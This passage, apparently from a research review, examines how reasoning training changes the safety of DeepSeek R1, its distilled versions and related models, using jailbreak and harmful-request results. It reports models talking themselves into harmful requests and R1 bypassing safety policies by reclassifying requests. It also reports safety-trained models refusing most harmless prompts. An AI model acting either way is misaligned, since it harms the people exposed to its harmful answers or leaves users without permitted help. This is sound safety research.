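Suppose that a model accepts 100 units of content, 20 of them dangerous, so that $V$ is 20%. If thinking makes it reject 10 of those units, including 8 dangerous ones, $V$ falls to $12/90$, or 13.3%. If only one of the 10 rejected units were dangerous, $V$ would rise to $19/90$, or 21.1%. Whether $V$ falls therefore depends mostly on the second assumption, which comes close to assuming that thinking improves the model's judgement.

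Extra detail has the opposite effect. In the first case, the dangerous answers would need to be 1.5 times as detailed to cancel the fall in $V$. Lu and colleagues assume that chain-of-thought reasoning inherently adds detail, without deriving this.

The first assumption fits poorly with the experiments of Yamaguchi and colleagues, in which different reasoning about the same prompt led to very different answers. The theory also assumes that the model's idea of what is acceptable shrinks with each step of reasoning, because the model may recognize a danger it first missed. But Ren and colleagues found that a model can also persuade itself that a dangerous request is educational. The theory predicts that thinking makes jailbreaks rarer, yet thinking raised the unsafe rate in most of the Qwen3 tests. The MoreThink results fit that prediction better, but only when MoreThink is compared with normal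 thinking.

There is more evidence that thinking makes unsafe answers more detailed. Zhou and colleagues found R1's unsafe answers more useful to an attacker than V3's, but the two models have different weights, so thinking may not explain the difference. *SafeRBench* avoids this problem by comparing the same Qwen3 models with and without thinking. Thinking made the largest model's unsafe responses more actionable but had the opposite effect in mid-sized models, so it doesn't always add detail.

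### Making V3 reason first

The reverse test keeps V3's weights and asks V3 to reason before it answers. A neutral instruction to work through the request is better than an instruction to consider whether the request is safe, which would combine the effect of reasoning with that of a safety reminder. V3 should be able to reason this way without much difficulty because its training already included some reasoning distilled from an R1-type model.

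The result needn't match the one from R1. Take DeepSeek's measured jailbreak rates again, and fill in the other two cells with invented numbers.

| | No reasoning first | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 36.4% (measured) | 40% (invented) |
| R1 | 30% (invented) | 85.9% (measured) |

Here thinking adds 55.9 points in R1 but only 3.6 in V3. The harm would come from the combination of thinking and R1's weights, perhaps because R1 learned in training to reason towards an answer no matter what. Testing R1 alone with and without thinking would measure the 55.9-point difference but couldn't show that the effect was specific to R1.

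In a related experiment on political censorship, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) gave each of R1's chains of thought to V3 as a new prompt and flagged the cases where V3's answer was inconsistent with R1's. R1 writes both the reasoning and the answer itself, although the paper describes the experiment as a reconstruction of how R1 works, with a base model writing the final answer. The experiment is more useful as a way to keep the reasoning the same while changing the weights that write the answer. An inconsistency then suggests that R1 left something out when it moved from its reasoning to its answer, but it could also arise because V3 received the reasoning as a user's message. Since R1 did the reasoning, the experiment doesn't show how V3 would answer after thinking for itself.

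## Experiments that change reasoning training and safety training separately

To measure what reasoning training did to a model's weights, researchers need to compare the same model before and after the training, with as little else changed as possible. A thinking-off test can't show this because it keeps the weights fixed. One before-and-after pair exists for R1's own supervised data, and several groups have run similar experiments on smaller models. In most of these experiments, supervised training on long chains of thought made a chat model less safe, while reinforcement learning on checkable answers had a much smaller effect.

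### A chat model retrained on R1's data

DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-70B without reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning Meta's chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the roughly 800,000 examples from R1's second SFT round. Zhou and colleagues tested both models, and the table shows how often each responded safely. The last column gives the difference between R1 and V3 on the same tests.

| Test | Llama-3.3 | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Change (points) | R1 minus V3 (points) |
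|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 52.9% | 46.0% | −6.9 | +12.8 |
| MITRE cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | −4.8 | −7.2 |
| Code-interpreter misuse | 70.4% | 43.2% | −27.2 | −32.6 |
| Phishing | 4.0% | 0.0% | −4.0 | 0.0 |

The drop on the MITRE requests is within sampling error, but the other three drops are not. Retraining also raised the model's average score for phishing skill from 1.61 to 1.96 out of 5. It didn't make the model more willing to answer in general, since the share of harmless XSTest prompts it fully answered fell from 96.8% to 94.8%. The retrained model was more than 20 points less safe than Llama in some AirBench categories, including security risks, but 11 points safer on hate and toxicity.

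Comparing Llama-3.3 with its R1-distilled version isolates the effect of fine-tuning better than comparing V3 with R1. DeepSeek built the distilled model from Llama-3.3's weights after Meta's chat and safety training, so any difference between the two must come from DeepSeek's fine-tuning, which included training the model to reason before answering. V3 and R1 share a base model, but each had its own post-training.

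On code-interpreter misuse, the 27.2-point drop in the Llama pair is close to the 32.6-point gap between V3 and R1, so R1's supervised data could explain much of its weakness there. On AirBench, however, the same data made Llama less safe, while R1 is safer than V3. R1's safety reward, which the distilled model never had, may have made up the difference, or V3 may be weak on AirBench. Yet on jailbreaks, Zhao and colleagues found that the distilled 70B model refused slightly more than its parent did.

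DeepSeek made its smaller distilled models from base or maths models that had not had this kind of chat training, so comparing them with ordinary chat models is misleading. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, the 1.5B distilled model gave unsafe answers to 55.2% of the prompts in AILuminate, an industry safety test, compared with 10.8% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. But the distilled model was made from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may have been unsafe already. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested the 7B version of that maths model, which gave harmful answers to about 60% of the prompts before any further training. Much of the 1.5B distilled model's weakness may therefore predate its training on R1's outputs.

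The same caution applies to *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), which compares Qwen and Llama chat models with the distilled models on risky questions. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct did best overall. Among the distilled models, the 32B was generally best at refusing and the 70B was worst, even though it was the only one DeepSeek had built from a chat model. The 70B was built from Llama, whose weaker Chinese may be part of the reason.

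### Reasoning or ordinary forgetting

Even the comparison between the two Llama models can't show that reasoning made the model less safe. Neural networks tend to lose earlier training when a developer trains them on something else, so a chat model might refuse less after enough training on an unrelated subject such as cooking. Zhou and colleagues themselves suggest that fine-tuning may have inadvertently degraded Llama's safety training.

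A good control would retrain Llama on equally long answers that contain no reasoning, with the same number of tokens and the same learning rate. If this lowered its code-interpreter score by 20 points, reasoning could explain only about 7 points of the 27-point drop. If it lowered the score by 2 points, reasoning would explain nearly all of the drop.

Ren and colleagues' comparison of training with and without chains of thought comes close to changing reasoning training alone. It rules out the subject matter and the final answers as the main cause of the lost safety. However, the examples with reasoning were also far longer, so the models given them trained on many more tokens.

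In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small Qwen chat models on 10,000 harmless examples of maths, code and general reasoning with long thinking traces.

| Measure | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled (HEx-PHI) | 10.0% | 20.3% | 13.3% | 25.3% |
| Safety knowledge (SafetyBench) | 69.1% | 57.9% | 79.5% | 76.5% |
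| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29.7% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 35.7% |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 4.2% | 5.8% | 10.4% | 10.8% |

Both models fulfilled about twice as many harmful requests, but their reasoning scores barely changed. The cause in this experiment must therefore be something about the training other than greater reasoning ability, such as the style of the examples or the amount of training.

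As a check, the researchers trained the 3B model on MetaMathQA, a set of step-by-step maths solutions without thinking markers. This time the model's reasoning got worse. The two datasets differ in subject and style as well as length, so the check can't serve as the missing control.

The loss of safety also didn't appear in every model. Ministral 3 3B became much worse at reasoning after the same kind of training but fulfilled no more harmful requests on HEx-PHI, so a model can lose much of its reasoning ability without losing its refusals. Gemma 3 4B had mixed safety results. Two runs with a 14B Qwen model also didn't meet the researchers' criterion, which requires safety to fall while reasoning holds up. That result is harder to interpret, because a model can fail the criterion by getting worse at both.

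*When Thinking Backfires* reports similarly mixed results. After fine-tuning on logic puzzles and commonsense questions, OLMo2-1B showed 5.1 and 4.1 points less harmful behavior on HEx-PHI. But fine-tuned models generally did worse on HarmBench and on AgentHarm, which tests agents on harmful tasks.

Zhu and colleagues examined the activations of their Qwen models after training. A simple classifier could still use them to tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy. Another classifier could predict before training whether the model would refuse, but afterward it did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The researchers conclude that the model still recognizes harm but no longer acts on it. That conclusion is too strong, because the retrained models still didn't fulfil at least about three quarters of the harmful requests.

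They then repeated the training with a penalty. For each layer $\ell$, they had found a "safety direction" in the activations that separates refusing from complying. Fine-tuning shifts the activations from $h_{\text{before},\ell}$ to $h_{\text{after},\ell}$, and the part of the shift along the safety direction $\hat{S}_\ell$ is

$$d_\ell = (h_{\text{after},\ell} - h_{\text{before},\ell}) \cdot \hat{S}_\ell.$$

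A negative value means that the layer has moved away from refusing. The penalty grows with $d_\ell^2$, so it discourages movement along this direction in the chosen layers while still letting the model learn from the reasoning examples. Both models regained their safety and kept their reasoning scores without any added safety examples.

This is good evidence that models can learn from R1-style data without losing their refusals. The explanation based on directions is less well supported. In the 7B model, the layers studied moved away from refusing by an average of 7.08 units. In the 3B model, the shifts nearly cancelled out, averaging −0.013, but the harmfulness rate rose almost as much as in the 7B model.

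### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

Cho and colleagues used Qwen models to compare R1's two kinds of reasoning training: supervised training on chains of thought and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. They sent 1,418 harmful prompts from five test sets to each model before and after reasoning training, and labeled the answers with HarmBench's classifier.

On average, supervised reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers by 24.75 points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 3.2. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning of this kind preserves safety. The results for individual models are less consistent. Each rate below is the average of a model's five published rates, weighted by the number of prompts.

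| Starting model | Reasoning training | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% | +34.3 |
| | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% | +15.2 |
| | Reinforcement, maths | 9.8% | 13.8% | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement, maths | 14.5% | 16.9% | +2.3 |
| | Reinforcement, code | 14.5% | 15.2% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | Reinforcement, maths | 26.0% | 28.6% | +2.6 |
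| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement, maths (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% | −8.8 |
| | Reinforcement, maths (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% | −20.4 |

The average improvement comes entirely from the two runs on the maths model, which was very unsafe to begin with. Harmful answers became slightly more common in the other four runs, and in the 32B model the increase was larger than sampling error.

The 32B rows are the most useful because all three models started from the same weights. Reinforcement learning added 4 points, and supervised training added 15 or 34. The groups used different problems and different amounts of training, so the exact sizes don't mean much, but the gap between the two methods is large enough to take seriously. The two supervised models differ by 19 points, which suggests that the choice of examples matters a great deal.

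Reinforcement learning may harm a model's safety less than SFT because it adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already gives, whereas SFT trains the model to imitate text that another model wrote. Earlier work on fine-tuning also found that training a model on its own answers harms its refusals less than training it on unfamiliar ones.

Cho and colleagues offer a mathematical argument as well. They treat a model as choosing among patterns of response. Let $p(r)$ be the starting probability of pattern $r$ and $g(r)$ the chance that it earns the reward. If training finds the best possible balance between the reward and the penalty $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model, the new probability is proportional to

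$$p(r)\,w(r), \qquad w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}.$$

Successful patterns become more common. If $s(r)$ is the chance that a pattern gives a safe answer, the overall safe rate changes by

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

where both quantities use the starting probabilities. If safety and success are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the safe rate stays the same.

Take an invented model that half the time persists until it has an answer, and half the time stops when something looks wrong. Persisting is safe in 60% of cases and stopping in 90%, so the model starts with a safe rate of 75%. If training gives persisting three times the weight of stopping, the safe rate becomes

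$$\frac{3 \times 60 + 1 \times 90}{4} = 67.5\%.$$

The formula's weakness is that it treats each prompt separately, so the argument largely assumes that training on one kind of prompt doesn't affect responses to another. A request for malware has no checkable answer and earns no reward, so the formula predicts no change there. But the model uses the same weights for maths problems and malware requests, and a habit of persisting learned on one can carry over to the other.

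The paper also proves an upper limit on the change when safety and success are related, but the limit can be too loose to be useful. For example, the limit is 100 percentage points when the penalty is very small and half of the starting probability is on patterns that always succeed, with the other half on patterns that always fail.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* gives safety scores after each stage of training, which DeepSeek never published for R1. It tested the 7B version of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released a chat branch (Instruct) and a reasoning branch (Think) from the same base model. Both branches went through SFT, direct preference optimization (DPO), and reinforcement learning, in that order. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The table shows unsafe rates for final answers only, on AILuminate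 and on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests.

| Stage | SORRY-Bench, Instruct | SORRY-Bench, Think | AILuminate, Instruct | AILuminate, Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| After DPO | 5.3% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 18.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

The reasoning branch was less safe at every stage. The gap was already 5.9 and 9.0 points after SFT, and shrank to 3.7 and 5.5 points during reinforcement learning. This fits Cho and colleagues' finding that supervised training reduces safety more than reinforcement learning does. But the two branches also differ in their data and objectives, so comparing them is confounded in much the same way as comparing V3 and R1. Small changes between stages may also be noise, since retesting one checkpoint changed its SORRY-Bench rate from 3.0% to 3.9%.

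Models that read images show a similar loss of safety. In *SafeMLRM*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared five such reasoning models with the four chat models they came from. The average attack success rate was 28.2% for the chat models and 59.5% for the reasoning models. When the researchers graded only the answers, not the reasoning, the increase was still 25.9 percentage points. On requests about illegal activity, one model's attack success rate rose from under 3% to over 50%.

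A model built on Llama seemed to be an exception, with attack success falling by 4.8 points. Fang and colleagues suggest that it could help developers design safer reasoning models, but their detailed scores are less encouraging. On one of the two tests, the model's average harm score, out of 5, fell from 2.3 to 2.0 for plain requests but rose from 2.5 to 3.4 for jailbreaks. The study also doesn't separate the effects of supervised training and reinforcement learning, so it's unclear which caused the general decline in safety.

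### Safety training with the reasoning kept

The opposite experiment starts with a reasoning model and adds safety training. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, did this with five of DeepSeek's distilled models. They had noticed that R1 often mentions a risk in its reasoning and then helps anyway, so they used R1 itself to write better examples:

1. They collected harmful requests, some plainly worded and some with jailbreaks.
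2. They gave each one to R1 with an instruction to look for risks while thinking and to refuse clearly if it found an obvious one.
3. They threw out every response without an explicit refusal, which left 10,000 examples for plain requests and 5,000 for jailbreaks.
4. They fine-tuned the distilled models on these examples for one epoch, or about 117 steps, at a learning rate of 0.000005.

The researchers first gave R1 detailed safety policies, but its reasoning sometimes bypassed them by classifying a harmful request under a less restricted category. They therefore settled for a simple instruction.

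The table shows results before and after the training. Harm scores run from 0 to 1 and come from jailbreaks that another language model wrote and refined. The last column shows the average score on four tests of maths, science and programming.

| Size | Harm score, jailbreaks | Harmful XSTest prompts fully refused | Harmless XSTest prompts fully answered | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
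| 1.5B | 0.48 → 0.02 | 35.5% → 85.5% | 78.4% → 18.4% | 40.8 → 38.8 |
| 7B | 0.61 → 0.11 | 35.5% → 98.0% | 90.0% → 9.6% | 59.5 → 58.5 |
| 8B | 0.71 → 0.25 | 24.5% → 87.0% | 90.8% → 56.8% | 55.4 → 54.6 |
| 14B | 0.72 → 0.15 | 24.5% → 87.0% | 94.0% → 74.8% | 68.0 → 69.1 |
| 32B | 0.73 → 0.27 | 26.5% → 81.0% | 94.0% → 79.2% | 71.0 → 69.9 |

Refusals of harmful prompts rose by at least 50 points at every model size, while the reasoning average changed by no more than 2 points. Evidently, a little safety training can change how often a reasoning model refuses without reducing its ability much.

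The training also made the models refuse harmless prompts much more often. The 7B model went from answering nine in ten harmless prompts to answering fewer than one in ten, so the paper's description of the increase as "slight" is hard to accept for that model. Every training example ended in a refusal, so the models saw no examples of when to help. The larger models did better, but even the 32B model fully refused 18.8% of the harmless prompts, up from 4.8%.

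In other studies, safety training did reduce reasoning ability. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports on three reasoning models built from the same 32B Qwen chat model with different reasoning data. Training on direct refusals cut the harmful score by 59.6%, and training on SafeChain's examples, which include safe reasoning, cut it by 29.1%. Both lowered reasoning accuracy, direct refusals more so. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to the mismatch between short refusals and a reasoning model's usual long answers, so they had R1 write the answers they used for training. *Beyond SFT* (2025) also finds that supervised safety training can harm reasoning, depending on the quality of the examples, and reports more consistent safety gains from reinforcement learning.

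Reinforcement learning with a safety reward doesn't always work, though. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports that 300 steps of GRPO barely changed the unsafe rate of VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, from 15.4% to 15.2%, while maths accuracy fell from 93.0% to 88.0%. An evolution strategy worked better. This method makes copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores their answers and moves the weights towards the better copies. With only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, and a limit on how far the weights could move, it lowered the unsafe rate to 9.9% and kept maths accuracy at 92.5%. The same judge model scored answers in both training and testing, which may make the result look better than it is.

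The failed GRPO run is a reason not to assume that R1's safety reward made it much safer. DeepSeek also used GRPO to train R1 on that reward, probably for only 400 steps. But it used far more answers per step, so R1 may well have learned more than the model in the failed run.

### Two retrained versions of the full R1

Two companies have retrained R1 itself rather than a distilled model, mainly to remove its political censorship.

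The first of these experiments was *R1 1776*, a version of R1 that the AI search company Perplexity post-trained to answer questions that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 sensitive prompts in several languages, using human annotators and judge models to look for evasive answers. It also checked that the model had kept R1's maths and reasoning abilities.

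With *MAI-DS-R1*, Microsoft also aimed to make R1 less harmful. It trained the model on 110,000 safety and refusal examples from Tulu 3, a public post-training dataset, and about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics with reported biases. Microsoft says R1 wrote the chains of thought and answers for both sets. This training, like RealSafe-R1's, therefore stayed close to R1's usual style.

Microsoft reports that both retrained models, MAI-DS-R1 and R1 1776, scored 99.3% on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages about topics that R1 had blocked. This must be the share of prompts they unblocked, although Microsoft's summary says that MAI-DS-R1 "blocked" them. Microsoft also reports that MAI-DS-R1 reasons as well as R1, whereas R1 1776 did significantly worse on a Chinese maths test.

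Both companies removed nearly all of R1's political refusals on these topics while leaving most of its reasoning ability in place. R1's maths ability therefore didn't depend on whatever made it so quick to recite official positions.

Microsoft also sent the models 320 requests from HarmBench. According to the summary, MAI-DS-R1 gave fewer harmful answers than R1 or R1 1776, but the summary doesn't include the size of the improvement. The two retrained models were equally willing to discuss blocked topics but differed on harmful requests. Political and safety refusals are therefore at least partly separate, and a developer can reduce political refusals while strengthening safety refusals.

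Some tests reward any refusal, and V3 censors far less than R1, so R1's political refusals can skew a comparison of the two. Naseh and colleagues found that most of V3's outright political refusals concern the Tiananmen Square massacre. Running those tests on V3 and R1 1776 would remove most of R1's political refusals from the comparison, though Perplexity's training may have changed other refusals too.

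The results from the two retrained models don't establish why R1 was less safe. MAI-DS-R1 might be safer because its new examples reversed a loss of safety caused by reasoning training, or because they provided safety training that DeepSeek had never given R1, and the result would look the same in either case.

### The missing scores for R1-Zero

DeepSeek could settle part of this question with models it already has. *DeepSeek-R1* gives capability scores for R1-Zero, for the checkpoints on the way to R1 and for R1 itself, but safety scores only for the finished model. Since R1's final training run started again from V3-Base, two comparisons would cover it. Writing $U$ for the unsafe rate,

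$$U_{\text{R1}} - U_{\text{base}} = (U_{\text{SFT}} - U_{\text{base}}) + (U_{\text{R1}} - U_{\text{SFT}}),$$

where SFT stands for the checkpoint after training on the 804,745 examples. The first bracket measures the effect of the supervised data and the second the effect of the last round of reinforcement learning, including the safety reward.

R1's unsafe rate on DeepSeek's direct questions was 25.2%. Testing the SFT checkpoint on the same questions would show how much the last round of training changed that rate. If the checkpoint's rate were 45%, the last round would have removed about 20 points and R1's safety reward would look quite effective, but if it were 26%, that round would have achieved almost nothing. Outsiders can't run this test because DeepSeek hasn't released the checkpoint.

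R1-Zero's weights are public, so researchers can test it. Comparing it with V3-Base would come closer than any other test of DeepSeek's models to isolating how reinforcement learning on reasoning problems affects safety, but nobody seems to have published a safety measurement of R1-Zero.

The nearest substitute is again OLMo 3, whose developers trained five "RL-Zero" versions directly from the base model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports these unsafe rates:

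| Model | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| RL-Zero, mixed | 20.2% | 25.8% |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| RL-Zero, maths | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7% | 59.3% |

The five versions share a base model, but their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench range from 10.3% to 55.7%. The choice of training problems and rewards evidently matters far more than the use of reinforcement learning itself. The maths version, the closest in approach to R1-Zero, did slightly better than the base model on one test and slightly worse on the other. The code version did better on both.

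If R1-Zero resembles these two, its training left V3-Base's tendency to refuse roughly unchanged or slightly stronger. Cho and colleagues' results for base models suggest much the same. But these models have 7 billion parameters, while R1-Zero has 671 billion and was trained for 10,400 steps. The comparison with the OLMo base model is also shaky because the researchers gave that model plain text to continue but used a chat format for the others, and the format alone can change how often a model refuses.

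Another experiment suggests that R1-Zero's refusals may depend on V3-Base's pretraining data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models of 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial maths problems, so they could vary one training stage at a time. Reinforcement learning carried a skill over to a different story setting if at least 1% of the pretraining examples had used that setting, but not if only 0.1% had. They didn't measure safety. If refusals work similarly, reinforcement learning could build on those V3-Base learned from chatbot text on the web, but it would have few refusals to build on for kinds of harm that this text never covered.

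A test comparing R1-Zero with V3-Base should give both models the same requests in the same prompt format, several times each, because base models' answers vary a lot between attempts. R1-Zero also mixes English and Chinese within an answer, which could make a judge model's ratings less reliable, so people who read both languages should check a sample. Including harmless requests that sound dangerous would also help. If R1-Zero gave fewer harmful answers than V3-Base, these requests would help researchers tell whether it had become better at recognizing harm or had started to treat every request as a maths problem.
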